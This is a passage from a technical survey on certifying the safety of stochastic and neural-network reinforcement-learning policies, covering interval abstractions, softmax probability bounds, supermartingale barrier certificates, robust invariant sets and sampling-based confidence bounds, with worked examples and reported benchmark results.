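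Bacci chose the slopes of his custom templates by sampling the policy to see where its preferred action changes. For a policy that controls the speed of a car following another, covering one part of the state space took 450 rectangles, 334 octagons or 25 shapes from a custom template. He lists finding the slopes automatically as future work.

### Bounding the scores

The next step is to find the highest and lowest scores that the network gives each action within an abstract state. MOSAIC approximated each ReLU by a triangle, which allowed outputs that the network never produces. Bacci and Parker instead use *mixed-integer linear programming*, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers.

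For a ReLU with input x and output y, they add a variable t that is either 0 or 1, and a constant M larger than any value in the network:

- 0 ≤ y − x ≤ M × t
- 0 ≤ y ≤ M × (1 − t)

If t is 0, the first line forces y to equal x, and the second requires y to be at least zero. If t is 1, the second line forces y to be zero, and the first then requires x to be zero or less. These are exactly the two cases of a ReLU, so the constraints add no error.

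This precision makes the analysis slower. If n units could be either on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, although a good solver can rule out most of them without trying each one. Each abstract state needs two optimisations per action, one for the highest score and one for the lowest. Bacci estimates that this is orders of magnitude slower than the network analysis in MOSAIC.

### From scores to probabilities

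Softmax is not linear, so the solver cannot bound the probabilities directly. But a bound follows from the formula. Write zⱼ for the score of action j. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by e to the power zⱼ gives

pⱼ = 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(zᵢ − zⱼ) over all other actions i).

This probability rises with the action's score and falls when any other score rises. Its upper bound therefore uses the action's highest score and the lowest scores of all the others, while its lower bound uses the action's lowest score and the highest scores of the others. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the same two formulas.

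On the line, in the box from 1 to 2, the score for "left" lies between 3 and 6 and the score for "right" between 1 and 2. For the probability of moving right, this gives:

- upper bound: 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 2)) = 0.269
- lower bound: 1 / (1 + e^(6 − 1)) = 0.007

The true range is 0.018 to 0.119. The upper bound is more than twice the true maximum because it combines the highest score for "right", which occurs at x = 2, with the lowest score for "left", which occurs at x = 1. Wei and colleagues point out that bounds on the differences between scores can be tighter. Here the difference is 2x, which lies between 2 and 4 and gives the true range exactly. A solver could bound such a difference as easily as a single score, since both are linear in the outputs of the last hidden layer.

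The upper-bound formula in Bacci's thesis wrongly replaces each competing score with 1 minus its lower bound, instead of the lower bound itself. In the box from −1 to 1, the highest score for "left" is 3 and the lowest for "right" is −1. The printed formula uses 1 − (−1) = 2 in place of −1 and gives an upper bound of 0.731. This is too low, because the policy moves left with probability 0.881 at x = 1. The correct formula gives 0.982. The thesis's pseudocode doesn't spell out this step, so the error may be only in the printed formula. If the program contained it too, the results below would not be guaranteed.

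### Splitting where the probabilities vary

In a large abstract state, the interval for an action's probability can be as wide as 0 to 1, which gives no information about what the policy does. Bacci and Parker therefore limit the *probability spread*, the largest gap between the upper and lower bounds on any action's probability, and split every abstract state that exceeds the limit.

The pieces must be smaller where the policy changes more sharply. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the probabilities change at most half as fast as the scores. If no score varies by more than 0.2 within a piece, the spread is at most 0.1. Multiplying all the scores by 4 makes the policy more decisive, and the original scores can then vary by only 0.05 if the same guarantee is to hold. So a policy that switches abruptly between near-certain actions needs very thin pieces along the border between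 them.

To avoid running the slow solver on every candidate, the program first evaluates the network at random points in the abstract state. The spread among these points cannot exceed the true spread, so if it is above the limit, the program splits the abstract state without running the solver. Otherwise, it runs the solver to check.

The program also uses the sampled points to choose where to cut. It takes the action whose probability varies most and rescales its sampled probabilities to run from 0 to 1. For each direction in the template, it sorts the points along that direction and tries a cut at each position. A good cut has high probabilities on one side and low ones on the other. The program measures this with *cross-entropy*, a standard score for how badly probabilities match yes-or-no labels. For example, if four points in order have rescaled probabilities of 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, a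 cut in the middle scores 0.11 and a cut one place to either side scores 0.46. The program picks the cut with the lowest score over all directions. It also sets a minimum width for each piece, because the best-scoring cut sometimes leaves one piece very thin.

On the line, simple halving is enough to show the effect. With a spread limit of 0.1, the box from 1 to 2 ends up in three pieces:

| Piece | Bounds on the probability of moving right | Spread |
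|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 | 0.060 to 0.148 | 0.088 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 0.037 to 0.095 | 0.058 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.011 to 0.076 | 0.065 |

For a horizon of one step and a threshold of 0.1, the method certifies the starts from 1.25 to 2. The true region within this box runs from about 1.10 to 2, apart from the point 1, which lands exactly on the edge. The program stops because the spread in the first piece is already within the limit. Halving that piece once more would certify nothing new, but a second round of halving would certify the starts from 1.1875. MOSAIC would have continued, because it splits starting boxes whose failure bound is too high. Bacci suggests adding a similar rule to the newer method.

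A small spread at each step doesn't keep the total error small either. Bacci mistakenly writes that if the spread stays below φ for k steps, the probability of a whole path varies by less than φ to the power k. If the probability at each of two steps lies between 0.9 and 1, the spread is 0.1 per step, but the path's probability lies between 0.81 and 1. Its spread is 0.19, while Bacci's formula gives 0.01.

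### Finding the worst probabilities

Once the intervals are in place, the program computes the highest failure probability that they allow, working up from a horizon of zero. This calculation is called *robust value iteration*. The bound M(b, k) for abstract state b over k steps follows the same rules as in MOSAIC, except for the last one. If b contains no failure state and k is above zero, M(b, k) is now the largest possible value of

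the sum of p(a) × M(Ê(bⱼ, a), k − 1) over all actions a,

where Ê(bⱼ, a) contains every state that action a can reach from the piece bⱼ. The maximum is over every piece bⱼ and all probabilities p that lie within that piece's intervals and add up to 1.

Finding the worst p is easy. Give every action its lowest allowed probability, then hand out what remains, starting with the action that leads to the most dangerous successor. Suppose an agent has three actions:

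| Action | Allowed probability | Failure bound of the next state | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Push right | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to assign. "Push left" gets 0.3, which brings it to its limit, and "push right" gets the remaining 0.1. The bound on the failure probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55.

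The proof that M(b, k) is an upper bound differs in only one way from the proof for MOSAIC. In any state s of a piece, the policy's actual probabilities lie within the intervals and add up to 1, so they are among the candidates for p. If the bounds for k − 1 steps are valid, the true failure probability from s cannot exceed the largest sum over all candidates.

Those candidates may include combinations that no state produces. Laurenti and Lahijanian describe interval models as a relaxation of the exact worst-case problem, made so that each step becomes a linear program. On the line, without any splitting, the one-step bound for starts between 1 and 2 is 0.269, and the true worst case is 0.119. For three steps, the bound is 0.458 and the true worst case is 0.212, so the gap grows from 0.15 to 0.25.

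### Merging abstract states

A random policy can take any action from anywhere, so every piece has a successor for each action. With three actions and seven steps, a single starting piece leads to 3⁷ = 2,187 pieces at the last step, even if no piece has to be split along the way.

Bacci therefore tests an option that merges abstract states. If a new abstract state lies entirely inside one that the program has already visited, the program uses the old one instead. The bound stays valid because every state in the smaller set also belongs to the larger one. But the smaller set then gets the larger set's bound, which has to cover the riskiest state anywhere in the larger set.

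### The bouncing ball

Bacci ran the method on three control problems, using a four-core computer. In the first, an agent can hit a bouncing ball with a paddle, and it fails if the ball stops bouncing. Each use of the paddle carries a small penalty. The larger of two starting regions has heights between 5 and 9 and velocities between −1 and 1. With a spread limit of 0.1 and a horizon of 20 steps, the results were:

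| Shape | Merging | Distinct abstract states | Highest failure bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | yes | 1,727 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Rectangles | no | 18,890 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Octagons | yes | 2,489 | 0 | 33 |
| Octagons | no | 13,437 | 0 | 111 |

All four bounds apply to the same starting states, so if they are valid, the lowest one holds and the 0.63 is an overestimate. Bacci attributes this to a few very large rectangles. Where the ball is out of reach, the agent has learnt to leave the paddle alone, so its probabilities hardly vary over a wide area. Their spread stays within the limit, so the program doesn't split the area. The resulting rectangles contained most of the other abstract states, and when one of them touched the failure set, merging assigned its risk to every state inside it.

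Merging did no harm when the starting region was small. For velocities between −0.1 and 0, rectangles with merging gave a bound of 0 in about a minute.

The zeros may be less impressive than they look. Softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so if the bound really is zero, no sequence of actions could stop the ball within 20 steps, and any other policy would also have passed the test. But the thesis prints the value as 0.0, so it could be a very small number that Bacci rounded down.

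### Cruise control and the pendulum

In the second problem, the agent drives a car behind another car and has two actions. The horizon is seven steps. Each entry below gives the highest failure bound over the starting set and, in brackets, the running time in minutes.

| Shape | Spread limit 0.5, merging | Spread limit 0.5, no merging | Spread limit 0.33, merging | Spread limit 0.33, no merging |
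|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.62 (29) | 0.17 (64) | 0.084 (85) | 0.040 (176) |
| Octagons | 0.12 (30) | 0.12 (52) | 0.078 (60) | 0.031 (152) |
| Custom template | 0.53 (34) | 0.16 (48) | 0.47 (70) | 0.038 (113) |

At a failure threshold of 0.05, the three runs with the tighter limit and no merging certify the whole starting set. The other nine do not, and the highest bound in the table is twenty times the lowest. Bacci reports only these maximum bounds, so the table doesn't show how much of the starting set the other nine could have certified.

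Without merging, the shape makes little difference. The spread limit matters far more. Tightening it from 0.5 to 0.33 cuts the bound to about a quarter of its value but makes the run take two to three times as long. Merging hurts the custom template most. Its slopes follow the policy closely, so single shapes can cover large areas without exceeding the spread limit. Bacci thinks that these large shapes absorb the smaller ones around them, as the big rectangles did with the ball. He also concludes that the custom template did not improve time or precision, although it was the fastest shape in both sets of runs without merging.

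For octagons with the looser limit, however, merging left the bound at 0.12 and saved 22 minutes. Merging is therefore risky, because its effect depends on the shapes. If a merged model gives a high bound, it is worth repeating the analysis without merging before attributing the bound to the policy.

The pendulum was harder to analyse. This version has three actions, and its motion is not linear, so Bacci had to cut each abstract state into small intervals and approximate the motion in each. With rectangles, a spread limit of 0.5 and a horizon of six steps, the bound was 0.057 after about 70 minutes, with or without merging. The abstract states were already so small that merging added no noticeable error. The analysis reached the three-hour time limit at seven steps with rectangles and at six with octagons.

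### Later work on random policies

Few researchers have followed up on the problem. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) calls research on probabilistic behaviour under neural policies "scarce". For random policies over a limited number of steps, it cites only Bacci and Parker's 2022 paper and one successor.

That successor, *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), changes the training instead of the analysis. It divides the state space into "decision units" before training, and the network receives the unit rather than the exact state. Every state in a unit then has the same action probabilities, which can be found by running the network once. If the policy on the line received only the midpoint of each interval of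 length 0.5, the agent would move right with probability 0.076 from every start between 1 and 1.5. The analysis therefore no longer needs probability intervals, softmax bounds or the slow solver.

An ordinary MDP is enough for such a policy. Yang and colleagues also use the units to recognise reusable abstract states, which slows the growth of the model. They report tighter bounds over longer horizons than the previous best method. However, the policy has to be trained this way from the start, so the method can't be applied to an existing network that takes exact measurements as input.

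None of this machinery is necessary if the environment has a finite number of states. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* describes how to build an exact model of one policy acting in a given MDP. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) builds a similar model when a language model chooses the actions, by prompting it for one in every state the agent can reach. The software that ran the language models didn't provide their probabilities, so the experiments used a fixed random seed to make each language model deterministic. The results therefore hold for the language model with that seed, and another seed could produce different actions.

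Vinzent and colleagues report a lower bound on the failure probability, which these experiments with the interval method do not. They study deterministic policies whose actions have random outcomes, in environments with whole-number variables and no time limit. Their program searches for an actual starting state from which enough of the suspected failures can really happen. If it finds one, the probability of those failures is a lower bound; otherwise, the program refines the model.

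For one policy that stacks four blocks, the program placed the worst failure probability between 0.37 and 0.41, so the danger is real and further splitting would not remove it. The program finished 16 of 32 test cases within the limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. In several of the others, the bounds were still 0.1 and 1 when it ran out of time or memory.

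## Certifying a region with a single function, for a limited time or for ever

Box methods follow the agent step by step, so the computation they need grows with the horizon. The alternative is to find a single function on the states that bounds the failure probability from every state. Checking such a function, called a *certificate*, only requires looking one time step ahead from each state. If it passes, the guarantee can cover runs of any length.

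The idea comes from systems without randomness. Suppose a point x halves at every step and fails if |x| is 10 or more. The function B(x) = x²/100 is at least 1 in every failure state, and each step divides it by four. So a run that starts where B is below 1 can never fail, and proving this doesn't require computing its path. In general, a *barrier certificate* is a function that is below 1 on the starting states and at least 1 on the failure set, and that never rises from one step to the next. Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Stochastic Control*, compares it to a Lyapunov function, the standard tool for proving that a system settles down.

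### Bounding the failure probability

With noise, an unlucky step can push almost any function up. The probabilistic version therefore only requires that the function does not rise on average. A function V on the states has to meet three conditions:

- V(s) ≥ 0 in every state s.
- V(s) ≥ 1 in every failure state.
- From every state s outside the failure set, the expected value of V one step later is at most V(s).

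A quantity that never rises on average is a *supermartingale*, so these functions are also called supermartingale certificates. If V meets all three conditions, the probability of ever failing from s is at most V(s). Similarly, a gambler who starts with 4 pence, cannot go into debt and never gets favourable odds has at most a 4 per cent chance of ever reaching 100 pence, because a higher chance would make the gambler's average fortune exceed 4 pence.

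The proof uses the recursion for F(s, k), the probability of failing within k steps. In a failure state, F(s, k) is 1 and V(s) is at least 1. In any other state F(s, 0) is 0, and V(s) cannot be lower. Now suppose F(s, k − 1) ≤ V(s) holds in every state, and write E for the average over the possible next states s′. From a state s outside the failure set,

F(s, k) = E[F(s′, k − 1)] ≤ E[V(s′)] ≤ V(s).

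So the bound holds for every k. As k grows, F(s, k) rises towards the probability of ever failing, so that probability is also at most V(s). For any threshold p, the states with V(s) < p form a certified region with no time limit.

### Letting the function rise a little

For many systems no useful function meets the third condition. A weaker condition lets the expected value of V rise by up to a constant c in each step. The bound for k steps is then V(s) + ck, and the proof needs only one change:

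F(s, k) = E[F(s′, k − 1)] ≤ E[V(s′) + c(k − 1)] ≤ V(s) + ck.

As an example, add noise to the halving point. At each step x becomes 0.5x + w, where w is random with mean 0 and variance 1, and failure still means |x| ≥ 10. Take V(x) = x²/100. The cross term between x and w averages to zero, which leaves

E[V(x′)] = (0.25x² + 1)/100 = 0.25 V(x) + 0.01.

This is never more than V(x) + 0.01, so c = 0.01 works. For a horizon of seven steps the bound is x²/100 + 0.07, which is at most 0.11 for every start within 2 of the centre. The same function gives a region for any other horizon and threshold:

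| Horizon | Certified starts at threshold 0.2 | Certified starts at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | \|x\| < 3.61 | \|x\| < 6.56 |
| 15 steps | \|x\| < 2.24 | \|x\| < 5.92 |
| 40 steps | none | \|x\| < 3.16 |
| 100 steps | none | none |

The calculation used only the mean and variance of w, so the bound of 0.11 has to hold for every noise distribution that shares them. If w is Gaussian (bell-curve), the true chance of failing within seven steps from these central starts is far lower, below 10⁻¹⁵. But suppose w is 0 with probability 0.99, and 10 or −10 with probability 0.005 each, which also gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A point at the centre then fails with probability 0.01 at each step, or 0.068 over seven steps, against a bound of 0.07.

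Knowing more about the noise allows a function that gives a tighter bound. For Gaussian noise, V(x) = x⁴/10,000 rises by at most 0.00036 per step, and the bound for starts within 2 of the centre drops from 0.11 to about 0.004. Lavaei instead assumes only upper limits on the mean and covariance of the noise, so the guarantee holds for any distribution within those limits.

### A different function for each step

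The constant c must be at least as large as the largest average rise in V from any state, and the bound adds c at every step, wherever the agent is. In the example, V rises on average only when the agent is within 1.15 of the centre. From x = 6, V falls from 0.36 to an average of 0.10.

*Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) reduces this waste by using a separate function for each number of remaining steps. The paper works with the probability of reaching a target without failing first, and its method extends to plain safety. To bound the probability of failure, the functions V₀, V₁, … must each be non-negative everywhere and at least 1 on the failure set, with E[Vᵢ₋₁(s′)] ≤ Vᵢ(s) outside it. The same induction then gives F(s, k) ≤ Vₖ(s). The single function with a constant is the special case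 Vᵢ = V + ci.

For the noisy point, the functions Vᵢ(x) = 1 − 0.99ⁱ(1 − x²/100) meet these conditions. From x = 2, they give a bound of 0.105 for seven steps, only slightly better than the single function's 0.11. For 100 steps they give 0.65, while the single function gives a useless 1.04.

The extra functions add computing time. If a solver looks for all of them together, the worst-case time grows with the cube of their number, so going from 7 steps to 50 multiplies it by about 260. Mazouz and colleagues instead solve a sequence of small problems, one for each step. The starting states enter only the last problem, so the earlier ones have to be solved without knowing where a low bound will matter. One can either simulate runs from the starting states and favour the places they pass through, or favour low risk evenly across the whole safe set. The second option also suits a search for a region.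 In tests on systems with one to eight variables, solving the sequence scaled much better than solving the joint problem, and the bounds were competitive.

### Searching for the function

Guessing x²/100 worked because the example is simple. For harder systems, a program searches a family of functions, such as all polynomials of degree 4. The conditions then require that certain polynomials are never negative, which is hard to check directly. Programs usually require each polynomial to be a *sum of squares*, a stricter condition, because solvers for semidefinite programs can search for those efficiently. In the example, V(x) + 0.01 − E[V(x′)] equals 0.0075x², which is a square. The number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of variables, from 15 in two variables to 495 in eight for a polynomial of degree 4.

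Another option is to divide the safe set into regions and give V one constant value in each, so that its expected value becomes a weighted sum. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) uses a linear program to find V and the controller together. For a system with two variables and 100 regions, this took 2.4 seconds. V was at most 0.002 on the starting set and c was 0.00036, so the failure bound for 50 steps was 0.02. With the same function, the bound would be 0.18 for 500 steps and would reach 1 after about 2,800. A wheeled robot with four variables needed 2,400 regions and 66 minutes for a bound of 0.05.

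*StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) is a toolbox that offers both kinds of search for systems with Gaussian noise. In more than 30 case studies, it was up to 10,000 times faster than its closest competitor.

Reinforcement learning often already produces a function on the states, called a *value function*, which estimates the future reward from each state and counts later rewards for less. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove that under a suitable reward, subtracting the value function from the highest value it could take gives a valid certificate. Their result applies to policies that meet a requirement with probability 1, so it doesn't yet provide bounds for agents that carry some risk. The proof covers continuous states, but the experiments used a finite grid.

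### Training and checking a neural certificate

A neural network can take more complicated shapes than a low-degree polynomial, but a network that meets the conditions at a million sampled states may still violate them at states between them. The usual solution is to alternate between a learner, which trains the certificate, and a verifier, which tries to prove it valid. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) describes a recent version for neural network policies.

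The verifier divides the state space into cells. At the centre of each cell, it computes an upper bound on the expected next value of V. To cover the other states in the cell, it adds a margin equal to the cell's size times a *Lipschitz constant*, which is a limit on how fast the functions involved can change. If the total is below the lowest value V could take in the cell, the condition holds throughout the cell.

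For the noisy point, 100 cells of width 0.2 cover all the safe states. Each cell extends 0.1 either side of its centre, and E[V(x′)] changes by at most 0.05 per unit of x, so the margin is 0.005. With this margin, every cell passes if c is 0.02. The true value of c is 0.01, so the coarse check raises the seven-step bound at x = 2 from 0.11 to 0.18. Smaller cells bring c closer to 0.01.

When a cell fails the check, the verifier tests the condition at the cell's centre without the margin. If the condition holds there, the cell may have failed only because of the margin, so the verifier splits it. If the condition fails there, splitting cannot help, and the centre is a *counterexample*. The verifier then stops and returns all the violations it has found. The learner stores them in a fixed-size buffer and trains on them together with fresh random states. Its loss function, which training tries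 to reduce, measures how far V violates each condition. The loop ends when every cell passes, but it is not guaranteed to end, so a failed search is not evidence that the agent is unsafe.

A higher required probability of success makes the certificate steeper. Badings and colleagues scale their certificate so that it is at most 1 on the starting states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) on the failure set, where ρ is the required probability. For ρ = 0.999999, it must rise from 1 to a million between the two sets. A steep function has a large Lipschitz constant, which requires large margins and tiny cells. They therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. In one of their examples, with ρ = 0.9999, this change allowed cells more than 60 times as wide in each dimension. With this and tighter Lipschitz constants, they verified success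 probabilities of up to 99.9999 per cent.

In this loop the learner also adjusts the policy whenever counterexamples turn up. The final certificate therefore applies to the adjusted policy, and the original agent may still be unsafe.

### Scaling to more variables

The check again requires dividing the region into cells. Their number no longer grows with the horizon, because the verifier checks only one step ahead, but it still grows with the number of variables. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, measured this growth for continuous-time systems. They compute the training loss from bounds over whole cells instead of from sampled states, so a loss of zero proves the certificate valid. During training, the program splits the worst cells and merges neighbours that pass by a wide margin.

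The table gives their average cell counts and times for certifying a 95 per cent probability of reaching a goal without failing. All the systems except the pendulum are versions of geometric Brownian motion, a random process whose noise grows with the state.

| System | Variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 9,227 | 7 minutes |
| Brownian motion | 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| Brownian motion | 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
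| Brownian motion | 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| Brownian motion | 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

An earlier method, which trained first and verified afterwards, was about three times faster on the pendulum but ran out of memory at three variables. Kong and colleagues also trained controllers and certificates together. Their hardest case, a three-variable model of a tilt-rotor aircraft changing from hovering to forward flight, took 23 hours.

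For larger systems, the method uses no cells. It fixes all but the last layer of a trained network and chooses that layer so that the conditions hold at a million random states. This took 94 seconds for a system with ten variables. With a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹, the states where the conditions fail have a total probability of at most 0.013 per cent under the sampling distribution.

As Kong and colleagues acknowledge, the resulting success probability of 99.9994 per cent is valid only if the conditions also hold in the unchecked remainder. Even a small remainder can matter a great deal if most runs pass through it, and its size does not show how often runs do so.

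### From a given starting set to a region

These experiments used starting states chosen before the search began. For the two-variable system with 100 regions, these states formed a square covering 1/400 of the safe area. One could object that checking a set chosen in advance gives only a yes-or-no answer, when the aim was to find out where the agent is safe.

The inequality F(s, k) ≤ V(s) + ck doesn't depend on that choice. It holds for each state separately, and its proof doesn't use the starting set. So any valid certificate also defines a region, the *level set* of states where V is below a chosen value. With the scaling that Badings and colleagues use, every state where the certificate is at most 1 has the same guarantee as the chosen starts. Where the certificate is 0.1, the failure bound is a tenth as large. However, their guarantee covers a run only until it reaches the target.

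The level set can still be small. The linear program for piecewise constant functions minimises the sum of the largest value of V on the starting set and c times the horizon. This objective does not penalise high values of V elsewhere, so V may be close to 1 even in safe states. To find a large region, the objective must reward low values of V across the whole safe set.

The family of functions also limits the shape of the certified region. The level sets of x²/100 are always intervals around the centre. On the line from the first section, the true region had a hole at the centre, so no such interval could match it.

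### Safe for ever, or certain to fail

If c is zero, the guarantee has no time limit. Whether c can be zero depends on details of the noise that its mean and variance do not capture.

Suppose the noise w in the example is uniform between −√3 and √3, which gives it mean 0 and variance 1. From any safe state, halving brings the point to within 5 of the centre, and the noise then moves it by at most 1.73. The next state is within 6.73 of the centre, so it is also safe, and a point that starts in a safe state never fails.

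If w is Gaussian, it can be arbitrarily large, so from every state there is a chance of at least 1.5 × 10⁻²³ that the next step ends in failure. As on the line from the first section, a risk that never drops below a fixed level makes failure certain eventually, though here it takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ steps on average, or nearly seven billion years at one step per second. Even so, any V that met the original three conditions would have to be at least 1 everywhere, because it bounds the probability of eventual failure, which is 1.

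The same limit applies to Mazouz and colleagues' remark that setting c to zero extends their method, which uses piecewise constant functions, to an unlimited horizon. The extended guarantee is empty under the Gaussian noise and bounded safe set that they assume. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) state more generally, in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, that a system with unbounded noise leaves the safe set in finite time with probability 1, so they work with finite horizons. This holds only if the noise can push the agent out from wherever it is. For example, if each step changed x to 0.5x + xw, an agent at 0 would stay there for ever, even with Gaussian w.

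The uniform case is safe because it has a robust invariant set, like the four points on the line that the agent never leaves. One example is the interval from −3.46 to 3.46. From its edge, halving gives 1.73, and the noise can add at most another 1.73. Wu and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, such a set is the only possible source of lasting safety:

- The next state depends continuously on the current state and the disturbance.
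- The safe set is *compact*, meaning bounded and including its own edge.
- The possible disturbances also form a compact set, and the noise has *full support* on it. This means that values arbitrarily close to any possible disturbance occur with positive probability.

Then some start has a positive chance of staying safe for ever exactly when the safe set contains a non-empty robust invariant set.

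One direction holds because a run that starts in a robust invariant set never leaves it. For the other, let h(s) be the probability of staying safe for ever from s, and suppose it is positive somewhere. Under the continuity and compactness assumptions, h reaches a maximum m. Let S be the set of states where h equals m.

From a state in S, the average of h over the next states must also be m. No next state can have a higher value, so almost all of them have exactly m and are also in S. A run that starts in S therefore stays in S with probability 1, so m is 1.

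We must still rule out rare disturbances that would carry the agent out of S. If one existed, then by continuity all sufficiently similar disturbances would also carry the agent out of S. These have positive probability by full support. This contradicts the previous step, so S is robust invariant.

The proof also shows that the best start is safe for ever with probability either 0 or 1. Other starts can have probabilities in between, because a run from them may or may not reach S before it fails.

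Full support matters because the equivalence can fail if the declared set of disturbances includes some that cannot occur. If an engineer declared that the uniform noise could take any value between −20 and 20, no robust invariant set would exist for that range, although the point is in fact safe for ever. The continuity assumption excludes many trained agents, because a network that switches abruptly between pushing left and pushing right, like those that MOSAIC analyses, makes the next state jump where the action changes.

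### Finding the core and the starts that reach it

Wu and colleagues turn the theorem into a two-stage method. They assume that the dynamics and the set of possible disturbances are known, but not how likely each disturbance is.

In the first stage, a solver looks for a robust invariant set by searching for a function v that is negative outside the safe set and satisfies v(s′) ≥ γv(s) for every safe state s and every possible disturbance, with γ between 0 and 1. If v(s) is at least zero, v(s′) is too, so the states with v ≥ 0 form a robust invariant set S. For the noisy point with uniform noise and a safe set of |x| ≤ 9, the function 81 − x² works with γ = 0.9. S is then the entire safe set, so the second stage adds nothing.

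In general S is only a core, and the second stage looks for other starts from which the agent probably reaches it. The solver now searches for a function h that is at most zero outside the safe set and grows by a factor of at least γ, now above 1, at every step until the run enters S. Outside S, h cannot exceed some highest value H. A run that starts with h at least β can therefore keep growing for only so long, and it must enter S within

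K = ⌊log(H/β) / log γ⌋ + 1 steps,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For example, if H is 8 times β and γ is 2, K is 4.

The solver requires this growth only for M sampled disturbances. If M is large enough, then with confidence 1 − δ a new disturbance preserves the growth with probability at least 1 − ε in every state outside S where h is at least β. The run then makes K good steps in a row with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ, and once in S it stays safe for ever. The implementation requires M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m + 1), where m is the number of coefficients in h. For a polynomial of degree 4 in two variables, with ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.001, this gives 1,528 samples.

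This search maximises the average of h over states spread across the safe set outside S, so it finds a region rather than certifying a given starting set. Raising β then selects a smaller region with a better guarantee, without solving the problem again. In one benchmark, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe for ever was 0.97 for K = 1, 0.86 for K = 5 and 0.63 for K = 15.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on nine systems at 99.9 per cent confidence. The table shows four of them and gives the size of each region as a share of the safe set.

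| Benchmark | Robust invariant set | Safe for ever with probability at least 0.8 | Safe for ever with probability at least 0.5 | Largest certified region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (two variables) | 10% | 43% | 74% | 86% |
| 2 (two variables) | 67% | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| 4 | 30% | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| 9 (six variables) | 6.5% | 19% | 73% | 100% |

The last column is the least informative. For the six-variable system, the region in that column covers the whole safe set, but the guaranteed probability is below 0.5 for more than a quarter of those states. The region where the guaranteed probability is at least 0.8 is still about three times as large as the robust invariant set. Each of the nine systems took between 23 seconds and 17 minutes.

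In the first benchmark, the gain comes from taking into account how rare large disturbances are. The safe set is a disc of radius 1, and a disturbance d between −1 and 1 stretches or shrinks the distance r from the centre, so that r becomes r × |0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d|. In the worst case, d = 1, the distance does not grow as long as r² is at most 0.1, so the robust invariant set covers a tenth of the disc. Requiring safety under every possible disturbance therefore excludes the other 90 per cent, even though d is almost always between −0.2 and 0.2.

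Under the actual distribution, the chance of ever leaving this disc is below one in a million from any start inside it. The whole disc meets the threshold, but the method certifies only 43 per cent of it. The method does not use the distribution, and with ε = 0.03 it cannot guarantee a probability above 0.97 for any start outside the core. A smaller ε would raise this limit but require more samples.

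The first stage doesn't have to find the largest core. In the second benchmark, Wu and colleagues replaced the robust invariant set with one that covered 12 per cent of the safe set, and the largest certified region shrank only from 94 to 89 per cent. However, a smaller core can lower the guaranteed probabilities, because runs may need more steps to reach it.

All nine benchmarks have polynomial dynamics, which the solver requires. To use the method on an agent with a neural network policy, one would first have to approximate the network with polynomials and account for the error. The dynamics must also be known. If both the dynamics and the noise are unknown, and there is no limit on how fast the dynamics can change, long-run guarantees generally cannot be obtained. For that case, *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues,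 2025) certifies only the next step, for most states in the safe set, and reapplies the guarantee each time the agent moves.

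## Estimating safe regions by sampling

The methods described so far prove something about every state in a region, and the computation they need grows quickly with the number of variables. Some of this growth is unavoidable. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) studies the task of finding every input for which a network's output meets some condition. Even though this task doesn't involve runs, it is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. No known algorithm can do that without its running time growing exponentially in the worst case.

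Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that a method should be allowed to include some wrong states, as long as it limits their share and gives a confidence level for that limit. Random sampling can provide both the limit and the confidence level.

### What 299 safe starts prove

Suppose exactly 1 per cent of an agent's starting states are unsafe. A randomly drawn start is then safe with probability 0.99, and 299 independent draws are all safe with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or 0.0495. If more than 1 per cent were unsafe, this probability would be lower. So if 299 random starts are all safe, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of starts are unsafe.

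In general, to show with confidence 1 − δ that at least a share R of starts is safe, the number of samples n must satisfy Rⁿ ≤ δ, which gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln R.

| Unsafe share to rule out | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 5% | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| more than 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| more than 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

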